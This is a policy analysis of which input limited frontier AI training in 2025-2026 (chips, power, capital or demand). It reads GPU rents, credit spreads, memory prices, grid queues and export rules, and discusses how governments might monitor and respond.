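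Whether a credit warning about AI companies proves correct can depend on the time window. In November 2025, some people on social media took widening credit default swap spreads as proof that AI companies were close to default, according to *Oracle and CoreWeave Credit Default Swap Spreads Widening* (2025). The following spring, CoreWeave had little trouble borrowing. It closed an $8.5 billion loan facility backed by its chips on March 31, and in April it enlarged a sale of bonds and convertible securities because demand was so strong, The Information reports. A week later, it sold another $1 billion of bonds without a formal presentation to investors. The November warning was a false alarm over a six-month window, but it would count as correct over 12 months because of the trouble in October 2026.

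### What central banks have concluded

Central banks study AI debt mainly because losses on it could spread to the rest of the financial system. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half financed externally, mostly with debt. It warned that losses on lending could add to the damage from a sharp fall in AI share prices.

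*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that private credit funds charged AI companies about as much for loans as they charged other borrowers, although AI companies' share prices implied exceptional growth. The BIS, which serves the world's central banks, thought either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were expecting too much.

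Both assessments came out before the stress of autumn 2026. The BIS studied private loans and Goldman Sachs studied public bonds, so the 37-point gap in September is consistent with lenders changing their minds during the year but does not prove it. Neither institution tried to estimate when a shortage of credit would limit AI training. A loan can threaten a bank's stability and also pay for a very large cluster, so a central bank's warning about AI debt is not evidence that capital already limits training.

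### Daily prices and private terms

Credit prices are among the fastest signals. CoreWeave's bonds fell in the same week that Ornn's index of B300 rents peaked, about six weeks before reports of unsold servers and cheap sublets. The effect on computing should come later, since a neocloud that can't borrow in October will order fewer chips for the following year. Spreads could give several months' warning, but the single episode in 2026 isn't enough to establish a typical lead time.

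Credit spreads give a quick signal only for debt that trades. The asset manager Carlyle estimates that private credit could finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, and most private loans have no daily price. Lenders can tighten terms on these loans for months before outsiders notice, usually when a borrower discloses a new loan or a project stops.

For hyperscalers, concessions on new bonds deserve the most weight because they measure the current cost of raising more money. For neoclouds, the loans they close are more informative than their swaps, especially if the company discloses the advance rate, the guarantees and the customers behind the debt. The strongest evidence of scarce capital would be a failed financing for a project that already had a creditworthy tenant, a power connection and chips ready for delivery.

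## Reading the signals together when they disagree

In one week of October 2026, CoreWeave's bonds slumped and rents for Nvidia's B300 chips peaked. The slump was a sign that money for AI data centers was becoming scarce, and the high rents were a sign of a shortage of working chips. One problem could have caused both, since a neocloud that can't borrow can't add chips, and renters then compete for the ones already running. The two could also have had separate causes. To tell which explanation is more likely, an analyst needs to know how each kind of shortage would affect all the signals.

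### The pattern behind each limit

A company isn't limited by an input it has in surplus, so chips in storage rule out chips as the limit, empty data halls with power rule out power, and unused offers of funding rule out capital. A company with a surplus of all three probably lacks customers or has chosen not to build a larger model.

Rental prices for chips already in operation can rise in any of the first three cases below, so the other signals are more useful for telling them apart.

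| Signal | Chips limit | Powered sites limit | Capital limits | Demand limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent on running chips | rises | rises | usually rises | falls |
| Chips in storage | few | many, unless suppliers postpone deliveries | few at buyers, more at suppliers | many |
| Powered halls without chips | many | few | some, at weak borrowers | some |
| Wait for chips and memory | lengthens | shortens | shortens | shortens |
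| Wait for turbines and transformers | little change | lengthens | shortens after a delay | shortens after a delay |
| Loans for projects with a strong tenant | available | available once power is certain | scarce or costly | available, but few projects apply |
| Running chips offered for sublet | few | few | some, from tenants short of cash | many |

A shortage of capital can raise or lower chip rents, depending on who is short of money. If banks refuse to lend to neoclouds, fewer chips enter service and rents rise. If investors stop funding the start-ups that rent chips, there are fewer renters and rents fall.

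Capital and demand are the hardest limits to tell apart, because a company may leave chips and data halls unused for either reason. The best test is whether lenders will fund projects that have a creditworthy tenant. If they turn those projects down, capital is probably short, but if they turn down only projects without tenants, they probably doubt that customers will appear.

The signals also respond at different speeds. Quoted waits for turbines are slow to shorten, so if rents fall while turbine waits lengthen, it is more likely that demand has started to weaken than that power is short.

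### Testing the usual chronology

In a common account, the limit moves from chips in 2023 to power in 2025, to memory and chips in 2026, and to credit late that year. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave part of this account in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026), he said that the industry had moved from chip shortages to power constraints in 2024 and 2025, and that chips would be the limit again by 2027.

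The table dates each supposed shift to the month when a leading company, research firm or news agency described the shortage openly. These dates are judgements, and moving one by a few months would change the leads beside it.

| Supposed limit | Widely recognized | Signals that moved earlier | False alarms and misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | May 2023 | no public rent record to test | Nvidia's unsold stock in 2022 suggested a glut |
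| Power | November 2025 | PJM's capacity price (15 months), Three Mile Island deal (14 months) | chip rents fell |
| Memory and chips | March 2026 | H100 rents (3 months), memory prices (2 months) | hourly composite of rents stayed flat |
| Credit | October 2026 | Oracle's swap (3 months), Alphabet's bond concession (2 months) | swaps also widened in November 2025 |

Purchase prices and rents rose together in the 2023 shortage, which fits the chip pattern well, but the episode is a poor test of early warning. Nvidia surprised investors that May by forecasting quarterly revenue about 50 percent above analysts' estimates, and SemiAnalysis's history of H100 rents starts only in the second half of the year. One supply signal had pointed to a glut rather than a shortage. In mid-2022 Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion, largely for inventory it no longer expected to sell after demand for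 gaming chips slumped.

The power shortage of 2025 had the longest warning, but the evidence that it limited the whole industry is weak. A general shortage of powered sites should have raised chip rents, but the one-year H100 rental rate fell between the second quarter and October, just before Microsoft said it had chips it couldn't plug in. Cheaper computing on Blackwell chips explains part of the fall, but new chips weren't plentiful, because advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were scarce. Microsoft did lack power, but other companies had different problems.

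Patel's forecast for chips was right, and the shortage came sooner than he predicted. He argued that a developer can get a turbine quickly by paying double, but can't buy a spare chip factory that way. Within weeks of the interview, H100s were hard to find for rent. His forecast that power would stop being the limit is harder to confirm. If chips had clearly replaced power as the limit, many powered halls should have stood empty. In March 2026, about 5.2 GW of load in Texas had permission to switch on but was not drawing power, which fits his view but has other explanations. However, PJM's capacity shortfall grew, and in the autumn neoclouds were still delivering sites late to Microsoft. Chips and finished sites were probably about equally limiting.

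Credit was clearly under stress by October 2026, but the effect on computing was hard to see. The four largest hyperscalers had barely changed their combined spending plans, and Lambda could still borrow at 6.78 percent against chips rented to creditworthy customers.

An account Patel gave in March also changes how the credit alarm of November 2025 should be read. He said that suppliers had refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, until it raised $110 billion. That autumn's credit spreads were a false alarm about imminent defaults by AI companies, but they were probably an accurate sign that a leading developer was short of capital. Any effect on OpenAI's training would come later, when the capacity it could not order would have opened.

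### What happened in autumn 2026

Rents and credit spreads rose together only until about the middle of autumn. Rents then began to fall while spreads kept rising.

| Signal | September and October | November and early December |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | rose, with the B300 peaking in mid-October | one-month fall of 10% in B300 and GB300 contracts |
| CoreWeave's five-year swap | passed 1,000 basis points | reached 1,534 |
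| Oracle's five-year swap | reached 288 basis points | reached 385 |
| Spare chips | few reports | unsold servers and quiet subletting |
| Sellers' statements | Amazon's cloud sold out into 2028 | Nvidia's customers renewing old leases at higher rents |

The figures for the fall in contract rents come from SemiAnalysis, as cited in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of the contracts, it was the first monthly fall on record. The CoreWeave peak is an ICE Data Services figure for November 25, cited by 东方财富网. The swap rose a record 209 basis points that day, so it had started near 1,325, which may explain why another outlet reported 1,314 for the same date.

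SemiAnalysis thinks demand is still strong. By its account, AI labs and hyperscalers could borrow so easily for most of 2026 that they locked up almost all new capacity in five-year contracts. So few chips were available for less than three years that prices in that market became distorted. Three sources of supply then revived it:

- An Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies is bringing more than 600 MW online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
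- SpaceX is building up to 3 GW and plans to offer it on short leases, trusting that tenants will come.
- New US export rules have left about 300 MW that foreign customers were renting in need of new tenants.

At 480 chips per megawatt, the Nvidia program and the redirected capacity could hold about 430,000 GB300s. Buyers can now order up to 20,000 for delivery from February 2027 and negotiate the price. New supply would increase the number of deals while lowering rents, whereas weak demand should reduce both. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) also reports that B200 rents were still 48 percent above their late-August level.

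SpaceX's own behavior is harder to reconcile with strong demand. Elon Musk said the company urgently wanted to rent GB300s that were already running, to serve users of its Grok models. Yet SpaceX had just cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters, which are well suited to serving users, when it could have kept some of them for Grok. Existing leases might have prevented that, or the chips on offer might not be available until 2027. Musk may also hope to rent from others for less than SpaceX charges. His request is some evidence of a shortage of chips for immediate use, but little evidence about demand in 2027.

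A credit squeeze could explain September and October better. If neoclouds can't finance new chips, companies that already own them should be able to charge more. But CoreWeave and Oracle operate large fleets, and investors were treating their debt as much riskier. Long contracts may explain why higher rents didn't help. Patel said in March that more than 98 percent of CoreWeave's computing was on contracts of over three years. If rents on the other 2 percent rose by 60 percent, revenue would rise by only about 1 percent. The owners who gain from a squeeze are those with little debt and leases about to expire.

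The fall in rents in November doesn't rule out a credit squeeze, because companies had financed the chips that arrived that month several months earlier. A squeeze that kept neoclouds from placing orders in October would reduce supply in 2027. In that case, rents for capacity starting in late 2027 should rise even if short-term rents stay low.

Some of the credit stress seems to come from doubts about tenants rather than a lack of money to lend. On December 4, Oracle's credit default swap spread rose 21 basis points and its shares fell 7.8 percent after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Oracle builds data centers for OpenAI, so its lenders have to consider whether OpenAI can pay. The revenue figure was presumably a projection, since the quarter had almost four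 weeks left, and a company can miss an ambitious goal while growing fast. Still, when a credit spread widens because a tenant earns less than expected, the change belongs under demand in the table of patterns.

The case for early oversupply depends on several signals moving together. Start-ups were subletting servers, other servers were unsold, contract rents had fallen and some cloud companies had cut orders for server memory. Epoch AI also found in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If the 4.6-fold figure is roughly comparable with Epoch's May estimate of tenfold growth in token demand, demand growth would have to fall by more than half before capacity caught up.

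Oversupply would probably lower rents for large clusters too, but Musk said those rents were still rising. Independent prices for large clusters would therefore be the most useful new evidence. Until those are available, new supply in the short-term market and doubts about a few heavily indebted companies explain what happened in the autumn better than a general fall in demand does. One month of falling contract rents is too short a period to rule out an oversupply that is just beginning.

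### Limits that differ by company

Much of the disagreement goes away when analysts look at individual companies. In 2025, Microsoft lacked powered buildings, while xAI (now part of SpaceX) needed capital. SemiAnalysis reported that xAI's Memphis data center would be ready for its chips and that Nvidia had allocated them, but that xAI still had to raise the money to buy them.

| Company | Period | Probable limit | Evidence |
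|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | late 2025 | powered buildings | chips it couldn't plug in |
| xAI | 2025 | capital | site and chip allocation secured before funding |
| Anthropic | early 2026 | computing under contract | revenue grew faster than its orders |
| Microsoft | autumn 2026 | finished outside capacity | late deliveries, ample cash |
| CoreWeave | autumn 2026 | capital | bonds yielding over 15% |
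| Huawei | autumn 2026 | chips | output too small for domestic demand |

Anthropic's shortage came partly from its own caution. Patel said the company had deliberately ordered less computing than it might need, to avoid bankruptcy if revenue fell short. Revenue then rose by $4 billion to $6 billion in a few months, and he expected Anthropic to turn to cloud companies it would once have considered too unreliable. OpenAI had signed far larger contracts earlier. Two developers with similar products can thus face different limits, depending on how much computing each ordered a year before.

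Differences between countries are even larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centers in China. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the servers could draw. Moving fans and water vapor showed which buildings were running.

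Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of servers, and three were running by November 2026. They held an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together the chips equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate in H100 equivalents.

Part of that gap comes from the chips' efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power capacity in operation at 170 MW. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, that much power would run about 200,000 H100 equivalents, or two and a half times as many as Horinger runs. The rest of the gap comes from Colossus 2 having over five times as much power for its servers, so a shortage of electricity could in principle explain Horinger's smaller size.

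Chip production makes that unlikely. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. A single site with all of them and unlimited electricity would still have had only about 60 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had more demand in China than it could supply and had put off selling the chips worldwide.

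The evidence from Horinger itself is more ambiguous. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is full, which is the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. Empty racks are consistent with a chip shortage, but the rate probably includes ordinary servers, so weak demand for those could also explain the empty space. One building was nearly complete in February 2025 but did not start running until about May 2026. It lacked some cooling towers, which may explain the delay, but Huawei would also have had little reason to hurry if it had no chips to install.

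Huawei's chip shortage will also depend less on memory and more on how much computing its chips get from each gigabyte. In another study, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte grows from nearly three times to nine. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but get only one-ninth as much computing from each gigabyte. Its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, although an analyst who tracked only memory would think the shortage was nearly over.

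The November export rules shut Chinese developers out of data centers in Southeast Asia. This can lower rents for an American start-up and worsen a Chinese developer's chip shortage.

### Whether any of this reached frontier training

Few public figures exist for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025 and for a time the largest known run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The largest known run has therefore roughly doubled, while the training computation of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Two estimates for different companies' models are too few to establish a slowdown, and a developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

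*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

Comparing these runs with the largest sites shows whether developers were using all the computing power they could have brought together. The table assumes that each H100 equivalent can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and that training uses the whole of each site and achieves 40 percent of that speed.

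| Size of run | Largest site of October 2025 (370,000 H100 equivalents) | Colossus 2 in late 2026 (1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 days | 27 days |

The largest site in October 2025 was a Microsoft data center in Atlanta that OpenAI uses. A training run of about 80 days there would have been close to the normal length for a frontier model, so the size of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with OpenAI using nearly all of its largest cluster. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not said where or when it trained the model.

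Most Claude models, by contrast, would have needed only a small part of the computing capacity at Anthropic's largest site. Real runs take longer than these estimates because reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, uses chips less efficiently. Even so, maximum cluster size probably didn't limit most of Anthropic's runs. The company was short of computing capacity overall and had to divide it among customers, experiments and training. That kind of shortage could lead to fewer experiments or stricter usage caps without changing the size of the final run.

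The largest sites also kept growing through the memory shortage. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest site rose from 370,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025 to 760,000 in May 2026, and Colossus 2 has since passed a million. Such counts are more reliable than announcements. In January 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

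Epoch AI's list of planned sites points to slower growth. No site on it is due to beat Colossus 2 until October 2027, when a Google site should reach 2 million H100 equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, but the largest site would have about 5 million by then if the record kept doubling every seven months. Epoch AI published the trend in June 2026, so the autumn's credit stress can't explain the shortfall. The list may leave out sites companies have yet to reveal.

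The events of autumn 2026 came too late to affect models released that year. If they matter for frontier training, the effect should appear from 2027, and it may be smaller than one would expect from the rental market because the leading developers can outbid others. Patel knew of AI labs that had reserved old H100s for two or three years at as much as $2.40 an hour, when the chips cost $1.40 an hour to run. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so there were many smaller renters it could displace.

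Cheap small clusters could even help frontier training. According to TBPN Digest's summary of his February interview, Patel said that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating practice attempts. Chips at separate sites can generate these and exchange data every few minutes, whereas ordinary training has to synchronize every 10 to 20 seconds. A developer could therefore rent small clusters for the practice attempts and keep its largest cluster for work that needs fast connections.

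Growth in the largest training runs could also slow without a shortage of chips, power or capital. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that this may end around 2027. The largest runs would then grow more slowly unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

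## How far policymakers can rely on the signals

A rule on chips, power or finance changes frontier training most when it acts on the binding input, the one that limits the size of the run. The developer in the earlier example has enough chips for a 400,000-chip run, power for 500,000 chips and funding for 560,000. Extra power would not enlarge the run. Cutting power by 15 percent would not shrink it either, because the remaining power could still run 425,000 chips, but a 30 percent cut would reduce the run to 350,000. A government therefore has to know which input binds if it wants larger training runs. It can limit runs by cutting any input deeply enough, but much of the harm then falls on other users of that input.

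### Warning times and response times

In 2026, rents, memory prices and credit spreads moved two or three months before people widely recognized a shortage, but most government action takes much longer than that.

| Action | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| US export rule on remote access | 11 weeks from reports of drafting to taking effect, plus 90 days for existing customers |
| Higher capital buffer for banks | up to 12 months' notice |
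| US federal rules for connecting large loads | 13 months from the energy secretary's request to grid operators' proposals |
| EU program for AI "gigafactories" | a year after first expressions of interest, no construction |
| US subsidy for TSMC's Arizona factories | 27 months from the law to the final award |
| Long-distance transmission line | often ten years or more |

The EU example comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The paper also estimates that the typical time from approving a large data center project to running chips is 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Even if a government approved every site on the day it noticed a power shortage, the chips would start running two or more years later.

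By the time a slow measure takes effect, a different input may be limiting training. In the usual chronology, the limit moved from power to memory and chips in four months, and to credit seven months after that. A power line approved because of the power shortage would open long after credit had become the limit. For slow measures, the input that will be scarce when the work is finished matters more than the one that is scarce today, but few of the signals can be used to predict that far ahead.

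### The signals compared

The leads in the table are rough, and most come from a single episode. For queues, contracts, turbines and capex guidance, the lead is the time until the equipment starts operating. For the others, it is the time until the shortage was widely recognized.

| Signal | Frequency | Delay | Likely lead | Main false alarm | Who can distort it | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
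| GPU rents | hourly to monthly | an hour to a month | 0 to 3 months | swings in short-term supply | large cloud providers | confirming that working chips are scarce |
| Sold-out claims and sublets | irregular | weeks | none | new chips replacing old ones | cloud companies and tenants | finding idle chips |
| Memory prices | quarterly | weeks | about 2 months | over-ordering | memory makers and buyers | chip supply in the coming year |
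| TSMC's revenue | monthly | 10 days | 10 weeks at best | phone chips, higher prices | customers who over-order | chip output |
| Load queues | monthly in Texas | weeks | years | duplicate requests | developers | where developers want power |
| Power contracts with collateral | irregular | varies | several years | customers who later pay to leave | utilities | firm demand in one region |
| PJM capacity auctions | once or twice a year | days | about 15 months | inflated demand forecasts | utilities and developers | thin power reserves |
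| Turbine orders | quarterly | 4 weeks | 3 to 5 years | speculative reservations | resellers | later power supply |
| Transformer waits | irregular | months | none | old figures quoted as new | manufacturers | confirming an equipment shortage |
| Capex guidance | quarterly | about 4 weeks | months for servers, 1 to 3 years for sites | accounting changes, higher prices | the companies themselves | future demand for chips and power |
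| Credit spreads | daily | none | 2 to 3 months | lenders hedging | guarantors such as Nvidia | weaker borrowers' access to money |

Power contracts backed by collateral come closest to what a government needs. The fast signals suit a regulator who can act within weeks or only needs to know where to look more closely.

### The remote-access rule and GPU rents

Government action can also move the signals. In November 2026, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centers. The aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on shipments, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency.

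Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This is each chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, and added up across all the chips. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Meta used 21 times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those used for frontier training, as well as many that only run models for users.

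The rule took effect on November 19. Ornn reported a one-time fall in on-demand prices afterward. A rival index from the start-up Liquid Compute showed B300 rental prices falling 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24 (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States.

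That explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't establish how much of the fall the rule caused. Only the last five days of Liquid Compute's comparison came after the rule took effect, and Ornn's own B300 index had peaked in mid-October. Companies had also been reacting for weeks:

- In late August, Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026) relayed a report that the Commerce Department was working on the controls.
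- By November 9, Nvidia was requiring partners to keep 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.
- On November 12, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve chips abroad before any new rule.

Nvidia's quota would have lowered rents before the rule, while the rush to reserve chips would have raised them. SpaceX's price cuts and start-ups' sublets added supply in the same month. To isolate the rule's effect, an analyst could compare rents in Singapore and Malaysia with rents in the United States. If the rule was the main cause, rents should have fallen first and furthest in Southeast Asia, but the widely quoted indexes don't report rents by region.

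The episode is even weaker evidence about total demand, because rents outside China could fall without any developer wanting less computing. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, but the rule had cut them off from one source. Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, about six times the usual asking price if it held eight chips. Downing had given a price of $2.8 million about two weeks earlier. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

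A fixed amount of capacity changing hands should cause a one-time fall. Further falls would need more supply or weaker demand, but the rule itself may add supply, because data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or stop serving them. Another fall around that date would therefore not be good evidence of a glut.

The rule affected other signals too. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that some sellers refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, which is stricter than the rule. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled, and reported that banks had put related loans on hold. A US regulation caused the unused chips, idle halls and stalled loans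 in Malaysia, but someone who saw only those signs might conclude that demand had collapsed or that capital had run short.

### What governments already know

Governments hold some data that markets lack, but no agency combines it. The US government has much better data on power plants than on the data centers they supply. Its Energy Information Administration updates a list of existing and planned generators every month. The most detailed official estimate for data centers is a December 2024 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that they used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and projected that they would use 325 to 580 in 2028. The top of that range is nearly 1.8 times the bottom.

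In 2026 the EIA began pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia. A mandatory national survey would be more useful but could be challenged in court. In early 2024, the EIA ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, then dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the data after the industry sued.

The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Operators report each calendar year's figures by the following May, so a surge in January can take 16 months to reach the database. The public sees only totals, and the reports don't separate AI training from other work. The UK left the EU before this system began, and the clearest public evidence there comes from grid connection requests. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, reported that the queue of large users grew from 41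 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Like the queue in Texas, it includes speculative projects. A British bill introduced in November 2025 would put large data centers under cyber security regulation, but it mainly concerns attacks and outages, not how many chips are idle.

Grid operators' load forecasts would improve if regulators kept a shared, confidential register of connection requests. Forecasters would then count a project once, even if its developer applied in four states.

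Financial regulators may be able to see advance rates that outsiders can't. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve collects details of large corporate loans from the biggest US banks, including information about collateral. Its staff could use this data to look for chip-backed loans and compare their terms over time. Private credit funds don't submit equivalent data. Listed companies must publish accounts within about 40 days of the end of most quarters, but rarely separate spending on training from spending on serving customers.

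Export licenses show where restricted chips are supposed to go. The new rule extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying American buyers are exempt, but exporters must report those sales to BIS. BIS will still learn little about the domestic market, where chips need no export license. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. License records also omit smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

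The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote-access limits as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing. Enforcing these limits requires cloud providers to know who their customers are and how much computing they use. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from American companies that planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations or owned very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

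The EU's requirement is narrower but concerns training directly. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation. The developer must also document the computation and energy used. These rules apply to models offered in the EU. The Commission learns the size of a run from them, but not why the run wasn't larger.

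A short quarterly survey of the largest chip owners could fill much of that gap. Owners would report how many chips lack power, how much powered space lacks chips, and how much computing went to training. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so a dozen companies would cover most of the market. Owners might distort their answers if a subsidy or restriction depended on them, so the agency would need the authority to inspect sites and delivery records.

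### The cost of being wrong

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. With training inputs, the consequences of each mistake depend on whether the government wants to speed training up or slow it down.

For a government that wants faster growth, a missed power shortage means late data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center in the United States and found that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value over 12 years. For a gigawatt, that would be $5.5 billion. A false alarm could mean a gas plant that nobody needs, at about $2.4 billion per gigawatt. If those were the only costs, building the plant would be worthwhile whenever the probability *p* of a shortage satisfied:

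p > 2.4 / (2.4 + 5.5) ≈ 0.30

The calculation favors building even when the evidence is fairly weak, but it ignores who pays. Households can end up paying for an unneeded plant through their bills, while the data center developer bears most of the cost of a delay. If developers post collateral, as they do in Ohio, they bear more of both costs and have a reason to make the forecast themselves.

The $5.5 billion figure also holds only if chips are ready when the power arrives. China Times, which Stan cites, reported in late November that new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks, so a developer that had not yet ordered chips would gain nothing from getting its power six months early.

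A false alarm leads a government that wants to slow frontier training to restrict an input that isn't limiting it. The restriction raises costs for companies and other users while the largest runs continue, and officials may believe they have reduced a risk when they haven't. Even during a power shortage, taxing electricity would probably do little to slow training, because doubling the price of electricity would cost the model data center only $441 million, less than a one-year delay would. The harm from a missed shift is harder to put in dollars. If chips become plentiful and funding becomes the limit, a chip rule that once held back the largest runs may stop doing so without anyone noticing, and a developer could train a model for which it lacks adequate safeguards.

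A restriction can also help developers it doesn't target. The remote-access rule will probably slow Chinese training, but American developers could rent the capacity it frees, so the rule could either help or hinder the largest runs worldwide.

Rules that apply to the training run itself avoid much of this uncertainty. A requirement to report or evaluate models above a given amount of computation works whether the limit is chips, power or capital. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Regulators also need records from cloud providers to check what developers tell them. For governments trying to speed up construction, faster permit decisions and deposits for grid connections also depend less on identifying the limit correctly, because they cost little if it turns out not to be power.

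The case for acting on market signals is strongest when a measure is quick to start and easy to reverse. BIS, for example, issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce the system. A government that starts building a transmission line or a chip factory based on one quarter's data can't reverse that decision as easily.
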